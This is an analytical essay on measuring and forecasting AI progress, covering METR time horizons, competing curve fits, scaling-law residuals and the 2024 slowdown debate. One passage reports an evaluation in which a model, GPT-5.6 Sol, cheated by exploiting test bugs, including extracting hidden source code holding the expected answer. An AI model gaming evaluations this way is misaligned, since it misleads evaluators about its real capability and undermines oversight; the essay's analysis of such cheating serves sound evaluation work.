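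The longest tasks provide little information. By a rough calculation with a β of 0.57, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 5 of ten independent 16-hour tasks on average, and a model with a 32-hour horizon should pass 6.4. But the number passed varies by about 1.5 from chance alone, so ten tasks can't reliably distinguish models whose horizons differ by a factor of two.

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from five hours, the 196-day doubling time predicts a horizon of 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 89-day doubling time predicts 9 hours. The interval includes both, as well as horizons several times longer. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

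Cotra, who works at METR, still revised her expectations. In January she had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. A forecaster can reasonably revise a prediction based on many kinds of evidence, but the interval for Opus 4.6 alone would not justify declaring a trend break.

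In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest its task suite can measure reliably. This lower bound can be evidence against a projection that is far too low, but it can't show that a projection is too high or that progress has slowed, because models with horizons of 20 and 100 hours could get much the same results.

A second difficulty arose in June, when METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

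An evaluator can count runs in which the model cheated as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out, and near the ceiling the choice has a large effect. Suppose a model honestly passes five of ten 16-hour tasks, fails three and cheats on two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the same β as before, the corresponding horizons are 16, 30 and 45 hours. The highest is one and a half doublings above the lowest, or four to ten months of growth at the rates METR has reported. If newer models cheat more, this error grows with release date and changes the slope of the trend.

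METR added no new model to its results page over the summer. In September, METR (2026) judged how much Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research by testing it on five difficult tasks, including a low-budget contest to train a small language model quickly.

METR updated the chart in November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

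The longer tasks should let METR measure longer horizons. Their results should be treated as a new series, because the January revision showed that changing the tasks can change the slope. To compare growth before and after the update, METR would have to test older models on the new tasks, and some of those models are no longer available. Open-ended tasks are also closer to ordinary work, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on ordinary work have grown far more slowly than extrapolated.

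### A sigmoid with its bend in the past

Some critics doubt that the trend was ever exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function, and γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The estimated inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, was 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues concluded that a plateau was at least plausible. They said their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they didn't claim to have refuted such growth.

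The implied ceiling is only about 200 minutes. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is in June 2025. The curve must have been near 100 minutes then, because METR's estimates on the original suite were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 for Grok 4, released that July. A sigmoid's percentage growth rate is δ₁(1 − h/γ), where h is the horizon and γ is the ceiling, so by the inflection point it has fallen to half its initial value.

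Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling. METR had published a 289-minute estimate for it in December 2025, on the same suite and seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the fit doesn't include it. That estimate alone couldn't refute the curve, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes much closer to refuting it. The lower end of its interval is 318 minutes (5.3 hours), which is above the ceiling even if the ceiling is raised by 55%, to 310 minutes, to allow for the increase in GPT-5's estimate on the new suite. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is at least three times as high as the raised ceiling, so the fitted curve failed within months.

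The sigmoid's close fit to the older data was weak evidence in the first place. Ge and colleagues report mean squared errors of 27 squared minutes for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they fitted the sigmoid to minimize this measure, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, the early models hardly count because their horizons were seconds long, so the fit depends almost entirely on the latest models, which also have the widest error bands. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and the comparison didn't test either curve on data left out of the fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

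Their second model multiplies two components, one for base models and one for reasoning, each with its own sigmoid. The base component has its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. This hypothesis is more interesting, because a series of new technologies could keep overall growth close to exponential until one fails to arrive on time. The evidence for it has the same weakness. A version with exponentials in place of the sigmoids has an error of 2,875, while METR's plain exponential has an error of 340. But that version becomes METR's exponential if the reasoning component shrinks towards zero, so it could have fit the data equally well, and its poor score must come from the different fitting method.

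The two-component model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. By then METR's suite could no longer measure the best models, so the chart cannot be used to test the plateau directly. But the model's near-term path looks too low. If the time horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached only six or seven hours by July, or about ten after the same 55% adjustment for the new suite. Mythos Preview had passed both figures by May.

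No amount of early data can rule out every sigmoid. METR warns that when only the left side of an S-curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Anyone can refit the curve after each new record and move the inflection point to a later date. The sigmoid hypothesis is testable only if its supporters specify a ceiling or an inflection date in advance, as this paper in effect did.

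### Four trajectories with the same fit

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids part of the problem by analysing the passes and failures directly, with a Bayesian version of the item-response models used in educational testing. Like the method behind the ECI, this model estimates difficulty and ability together, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means a constant doubling time), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that saturates.

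All four fit the TH1.1 data about equally well. Moss compared them with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well each curve predicts an observation withheld from the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The forecasts for the 50% horizon, with 95% credible intervals, are far apart:

| Shape | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
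| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's 131 days. The interval assumes constant exponential growth, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the shape of the trend. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly changed from the initial assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

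These results are compatible with Epoch AI's finding that a single straight line forecasts METR's series poorly. Most of Moss's data come from after the bend in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's test included models from before it. Moss's leave-one-out score is also an easier test, because filling a gap in existing data is easier than predicting the next release. Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that including models back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the shapes. Moss then added them and found that the four scores differed by only about 3 points, although the older models introduced a kink that no smooth curve fit well.

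Even the date when horizons reach one month may not show which curve is right. A mid-2028 crossing would fit the straight line, the quadratic and the power law. A crossing before March 2028 would count against the straight line, and one after October 2028 would count against the quadratic. One month is also far beyond TH1.1's measurement limit of 16 hours. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact.

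### When equal jumps are not equal progress

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart require equal gains in ability. They kept the logistic curve but replaced log₂ t, where t is the time a task takes a human, with a flexible function f(log₂ t) that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The function is the same for all models, and METR's method assumes it is a straight line.

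They found that f is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch, where a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the horizon, can produce two false trend breaks. Suppose ability rises steadily at a rate that normally doubles the horizon every six months, but going from 2 to 30 minutes takes only as much added ability as one ordinary doubling. The horizon then doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes, grows 15-fold in the next six months, and goes back to doubling every six months. The chart shows an acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

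The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the 2024 acceleration on METR's own chart, even though frontier models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the stretch, and its published horizons almost match Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of ability once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996). In effect, METR has been plotting ability. An analyst who searched the corrected horizons for a breakpoint would be more likely to mistake the flat stretch for a change in progress.

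The evidence for the flat stretch is good but not overwhelming. Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted withheld results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. For most AI models, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, and it was largest for six with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Moss examined the same relationship and considered a straight line a decent fit. All the versions nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the dispute has little effect on recent estimates. It will matter more as METR adds longer tasks, because nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond the present range of about 30 hours.

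In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) takes the objection further. He argues that a claim of exponential improvement needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of capability, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of heat, and that no such scale exists for AI. If he is right, the chart can't show that capability itself grows exponentially. Forecasters can still test the narrower projection that the measured horizon will reach a given length by a given date, provided they keep the tasks and the method fixed.

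### The same trend at 80%

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. These are not an independent test of the trend, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. By the formula above, the ratio between them depends only on β. If β is the same for every model, that ratio is constant and the two series have the same doubling time. METR's headline method lets β vary between models, although in Nguyen and Fithian's comparison a common β predicted withheld results better on almost every measure.

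When β varies, noise in its estimate can make the 50% and 80% series disagree. In METR's first estimates, o3 had horizons of 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. GPT-5, released 113 days later, had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes. Growth between the two models corresponds to a doubling every 197 days at 50% and every 351 days at 80%. From the same test runs, the long-run trend therefore appears to have continued at 50% but slowed by almost half at 80%. This difference in growth comes entirely from a small difference in fitted steepness (β of about 0.63 for o3 and 0.57 for GPT-5) and is not evidence of a trend break. Over longer periods, METR finds the two trends very similar.

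Analysts disagree much more about the level of the 80% horizon. Moss distinguishes the "typical" horizon, which applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, from the "marginal" horizon, which applies to a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The two are identical at 50%, but the marginal horizon is shorter at 80% because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For the latest model in the data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

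Moss first thought that METR computed the typical version, and so took this to mean that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR replied that its method is closer to the marginal one, and Moss withdrew the description. The statistician's own marginal estimates were about twice METR's. He suggested that Moss's were so low because the analysis counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured human time, only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

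This dispute affects forecast dates more than tests of the trend. If the ratio between two definitions is constant, switching between them shifts the whole line without changing its slope. With Moss's straight-line trend, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the one-month horizon at 80% by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. If a forecaster projects an 80% horizon without specifying the definition, people can later disagree by that much about when the projection came true.

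The 80% horizon does have the advantage for testing that it falls on shorter tasks, which are more numerous and more often have measured human times. If it is between a fifth and an eighth of the 50% horizon, it will reach the 16-hour limit two to three doublings later, or roughly ten months to a year at METR's rate since 2023. But faulty tasks distort the 80% horizon more. If one task in ten is impossible to pass because of a scoring error, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 56% to reach 50%.

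## Claims that AI scaling had hit a wall

Forecasters plot the ECI and the time horizon against time, whereas a scaling law relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. It is a conditional forecast of how much the model's error will fall if developers increase the computation ("compute") and the data by given factors. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger models at the leading AI companies were falling short of their developers' expectations, and some commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall. That could mean that the error no longer fell as predicted, that a lower error no longer brought better benchmark scores, or that the improvement no longer justified its cost.

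### Predicting a model's loss

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. This stage is known as pretraining. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described it with the formula

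L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so ten times the compute lets N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted this formula to 240 of the original training runs, using losses recovered from the colours of a published chart. They estimated E at 1.817, A at 482, α at 0.348, B at 2,085 and β at 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two reducible terms add up to 0.157, and the predicted loss is 1.974. With ten times the compute, the reducible terms fall to 0.104 and the predicted loss to 1.921. The extra compute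 removes a third of the reducible loss but only 2.7% of the total.

Suppose a company trains the larger model and measures a loss of 1.935. The residual is 0.014, and the model has achieved about three quarters of the predicted improvement. Whether that indicates a wall depends on how large residuals normally are.

### How large a residual is normal

Two training runs with otherwise identical settings end with slightly different losses if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the initial parameter values and the order of the data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of 0.0027 for a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. A residual of 0.014 is about five standard deviations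 by the first figure and less than two by the second. Companies can't afford to repeat their largest runs to measure this variation. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating it more cheaply from the scatter among the last few saved versions of a single run.

The fitted curve is also uncertain, and this usually matters more than seed noise. Besiroglu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent. Suppose E is 0.03 higher than the estimate and the reducible terms are 0.03 lower at the 70-billion-parameter model, so that the formula still fits there. Tenfold compute removes a third of the reducible loss, so the prediction for the larger model would be too low by a third of 0.03, or 0.010. Errors in the exponents matter more as the extrapolation gets longer. If both exponents are 0.02 too high, the prediction is too low by only 0.002 after a tenfold extrapolation,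 but by 0.010 after a 10,000-fold one. The residual of 0.014 therefore looks unremarkable given the uncertainty of the fit, even though it is large compared with seed noise.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early, which distorted their estimates and made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably had fewer than 500. For the larger model in the example, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.85, while the corrected fit predicts 1.92. A forecaster who trusted the original fit would have reported a shortfall of 0.07, more than the entire benefit of tenfold compute, for a model that lay on the corrected curve.

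The formula itself may also be wrong. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that it fitted all the compute-matched runs in the same data well. But when they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times as much compute, the predictions got worse. Their own model also accounts for batch size (how much data the model processes between updates). On their own training runs, it predicted losses better than the older formula at amounts of compute up to 1,000 times larger. The models in these runs had at most 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the advantage holds at the frontier.

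### A change of recipe at the same compute

A scaling law holds for one recipe, meaning one combination of architecture, data and training settings. Researchers have disagreed greatly over which recipe to use. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050 and no floor. It recommended spending most new compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and train on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion.

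"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its claim that large models were being trained on too little data by training a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, on a large range of tasks, though both used about the same compute. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss should be about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, which is half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. A change in how compute is split between parameters and data can therefore hide a real shortfall from the trend or, if the split is poor, make the scaling law seem to have failed.

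Researchers needed years to work out why the two teams had disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly updates shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the gap to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points instead to uncounted compute in the model's last layer and a warm-up period that was too long for small models. All of these problems most distort the small runs that forecasters extrapolate from.

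Kaplan and colleagues' formula also has no floor. They saw no deviation from their straight lines, though they noted that performance would have to flatten out eventually. With their exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, compared with 2.7% in the example above. Anyone who extended their line to models of that size would see progress fall short of the forecast even if Hoffmann and colleagues' formula held perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between regimes.

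### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is loss, C is training compute and c is the floor on loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve. The small models were trained with the same methodology as GPT-4, which removes most of the problem of differing training recipes. Outsiders can't repeat the check because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

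Capabilities were harder to predict. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

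A disappointing benchmark score is weak evidence that the scaling law for loss has failed, because benchmark scores can depart from a smooth curve even when the loss doesn't. On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers as well as on the probability it gives the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to forecast. Benchmark scores are also more sensitive to the random seed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly in benchmark accuracy from seed to seed, while their ability to predict text from Wikipedia was relatively stable.

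### Scaling laws with bends

Some measures of performance do bend as models grow. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for this. With one bend, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is compute or another resource, and a is the floor. The exponent is c₀ when x is far below d, because the last factor is then close to 1, and c₀ + c₁ when x is far above d. f sets how gradual the bend is. Each further bend adds three parameters.

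In tests against four simpler formulas, this one gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. But as Caballero and colleagues point out, with enough bends it can fit any smooth curve. If its supporters can add a bend whenever a prediction fails, no result counts against it. To keep the formula testable, a forecaster has to fix the number of bends before seeing the results of the larger run. Caballero and colleagues suggest leaving the largest available runs out of the fit and choosing the number of bends that best predicts them.

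Even so, a sharp bend in a scaling curve can't be predicted from smaller runs alone. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed runs with 415. So the smooth curve behind GPT-4 could neither guarantee that the next tenfold increase would follow the trend nor show that scaling would hit a wall.

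### What the reports of November 2024 could show

The debate started with an article in The Information, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, about Orion, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* (2024), the article said that employees who had tried Orion found that it improved on its predecessor by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, Bloomberg then reported that Orion beat GPT-4 by less than OpenAI's engineers had expected, that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

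The reports that scaling had hit a wall relied on accounts from anonymous employees and included no loss curves, compute figures or benchmark tables that a reader could check. They gave neither a predicted nor an observed loss, so readers could not calculate a residual, the difference between the two.

Comparing GPT-4.5's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is also misleading, because OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, but only about 10 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. In the refitted formula, a hundredfold increase in compute that ends at the 70-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by 0.20, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.05, about a quarter as much. Employees who expected another jump like GPT-4 would therefore have been disappointed even if GPT-4.5's loss had been exactly on the curve.

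*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* makes one of the more specific claims, that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but this is also weak evidence that the trend had broken. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's compute, Orion had used 2.5 times GPT-4's compute by then. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a model in the middle of a long run has a higher loss than one whose learning-rate schedule ends at that point, so an on-trend model might have performed roughly as Orion did.

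The disappointment inside OpenAI is still some evidence, because its engineers knew what they had predicted. If Orion fell short of a forecast of its loss recorded in advance, the sceptics were right about the scaling law. If it fell short of hopes about coding or reasoning, the problem was in the link between loss and benchmark performance. The published accounts don't distinguish between these two cases.

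### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as tests

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, lists prices 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. This is reasonable evidence that pretraining at that scale was a poor investment for programming. The comparison is weak evidence about pretraining loss, because Claude 3.6 Sonnet was trained with a different recipe.

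Outsiders don't know how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and the high figures together give 4.6 times as much compute as the low ones. In the formula, that difference has about two thirds of the effect of a tenfold difference, so the predicted loss would be very uncertain even if OpenAI had published the observed loss.

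GPT-5 followed in August 2025. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports that some people then pushed back their forecasts for advanced AI, and a few talked about the end of pretraining. Its writer had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but argues that a small step from one release doesn't mean that progress has stalled. Epoch AI found large gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered when each came out. GPT-5 probably seemed like a small step because users compared it with several stronger models that OpenAI had released since GPT-4.

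GPT-5 probably doesn't test forecasts about larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A conditional forecast fails only if its condition is met and the predicted result doesn't follow, so a forecast of what happens when compute rises tenfold remains untested if compute falls. The climate projections that rested on wrong assumptions about the Sun and volcanoes were a similar case.

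Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and forecasts that GPT-5 would do the same were wrong. Forecasts of AI progress by date often combine a projection of compute with a scaling law, and the projection can fail even if the scaling law holds.

| Claim | Public evidence | Proposition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved less than hoped | Anonymous accounts | None clearly |
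| GPT-4.5 was weak at coding for its size | Benchmark scores, estimated compute | Link from loss to benchmarks |
| GPT-4.5 cost too much for what it did | Prices, estimated compute | Economic return |
| GPT-5 was a small step | Benchmark scores, user reactions | Overall progress, not the loss law |

### The sceptics' case and the record since

The sceptics' best argument is consistent with the loss law. Under the law, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the last, while the cost of a run grows with the compute. The predicted gains also depend on developers finding new text. Employees told The Information that developers had largely exhausted what they could get from public text, according to the account quoted by Marketing AI Institute. In the refitted formula, if data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, increasing model size could lower the loss by at most 0.08.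 That limit would be a wall in practice, even though every observation would still lie on the curve. The companies, which knew more about their returns than anyone else, moved their money elsewhere.

The first people to respond thought the claims were premature. In a social media post from 10 November 2024, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, one person wrote that the traditional scaling laws were "absolutely still a thing". Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) complained in *Scaling Laws* that commentators had seized on any pessimistic story to declare the end of scaling. Asserting that the laws still hold is no better evidence than an anonymous report that they don't, and neither side produced a predicted and an observed loss for Orion.

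Epoch AI's later explanation is more useful because it accounts for the companies' behaviour without assuming that the scaling law broke. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the training that follows it. New methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, spending $2 million on post-training and $20 million on pretraining could match the performance that previously took $2 million and $200 million. A company would then spend less on pretraining even if pretraining still worked as well as ever.

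This supports the sceptics on the economic question. At least in 2024 and 2025, larger pretraining runs were no longer the best use of additional spending. Epoch AI adds that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the very largest runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total. Some of these very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. Because training recipes differed among them, this is also evidence about the value of size in practice rather than about the loss law.

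Record scores on the ECI rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, with no sign of the broader slowdown that Sparks (2024) predicted. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks saw mounting evidence that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end". The rise in scores doesn't show that pretraining scales as before, though, because the index doesn't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of post-training.

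Epoch AI expected the retreat from larger runs to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. Once it made up a large share of the total, tripling it would take almost as much compute as tripling the whole budget, so labs could no longer get gains from post-training with little extra compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 a year later. Knowing its training compute is enough to settle that prediction, but testing the loss law also requires a loss predicted before the run, as OpenAI had for GPT-4, and the loss measured at the end.

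## A slow year after GPT-4 and the training pauses of 2026

The late-2024 reports that AI progress had hit a wall contained no figures that outsiders could check, but earlier that year anyone could see that the scores of public models had apparently stopped rising. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came out 352 days later and scores 126.5. No model since GPT-4 has led the index for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By the end of 2024 the record was 142.7, so the flat year now looks like a delay. After OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, forecasters again had to judge whether progress was being delayed, but this time they knew the cause and the approximate dates.

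### Three questions in early 2024

The ECI didn't exist in early 2024, but today's scores show what an analyst could have concluded from the first two records. The slope between them is 0.3 points a year. Both scores have wide error bands, and if their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the slope runs from about −6 to 6 points a year. The data were therefore compatible with progress having stopped, but also with roughly the rate at which models of this kind later improved.

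The analyst would have needed an earlier slope to tell whether the slope had changed, but Epoch AI's table starts in 2023. The best model in it from before GPT-4 is Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scores 109.7. Measuring the slope to Claude 3 Opus from LLaMA-65B instead of GPT-4 moves the start back 18 days and raises the slope from 0.3 to 17 points a year. The higher figure is no more reliable, because LLaMA-65B was probably not the best model at the time.

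Projecting growth of 8 points a year, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues later estimated for the period before April 2024, gives a score of 133.9 for the day Claude 3 Opus came out. The actual score was 7.4 points lower, about twice the combined measurement error of the two models. The analyst could therefore have answered the third question by saying that the frontier had fallen below its projected path.

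Much of that shortfall comes from starting the line at an unusually strong model. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, fitted with later data, rises by 6.4 points a year. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above that line, and Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 points below it. As a result, Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, although the line rose by 6.2 points between their releases. The flatness also depends heavily on the score of GPT-4's March 2023 version. OpenAI's June 2023 version scores only 121.9, and if the March version had scored the same, the record would have risen by 4.6 points in the year that appears flat.

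A frontier series also omits progress by developers behind the leader. The best score outside OpenAI rose from 109.7 in February 2023 to 121.1 in August and 126.5 in February 2024. This counts against the idea that the whole field had stalled. It isn't strong evidence that the frontier was about to move, because catching up with GPT-4 may have been easier than going beyond it.

### Testing whether the frontier caught up

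A catch-up test extends the old line and checks whether the gap between it and later observations closes. Here is the gap for a line that starts at GPT-4 and rises by 8 points a year:

| Record | Date | Line | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 133.9 | 126.5 | −7.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 134.8 | 127.6 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 135.5 | 128.8 | −6.7 |
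| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 136.4 | 130.0 | −6.4 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 138.2 | 136.6 | −1.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.3 | 142.7 | +2.4 |

By this test, the frontier closed the gap within ten months, thanks to reasoning models. In June 2024, an analyst would still have seen something close to a level shift, because growth had resumed but the gap had barely narrowed.

The shortfall didn't last, but this result isn't evidence that the old trend resumed. The frontier kept rising faster than the line after crossing it, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was 10 points above it. Any series that grows faster than a line will eventually cross it, so the analyst has to set a deadline in advance. The analyst also has to fix the slope in advance, because the choice can change the result. If GPT-4 is left out, the early slope is 11.5 points a year, the line reaches 146.5 in December 2024,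 and o1 falls almost 4 points short.

GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to set a record among non-reasoning models, was still 4.2 points below the 8-point line in February 2025. Developers had by then moved much of their effort to reasoning models, so this gap isn't a good guide to what would have happened without them. If the line starts 3.2 points lower, to correct for GPT-4's unusual strength, the gap shrinks to about 1 point.

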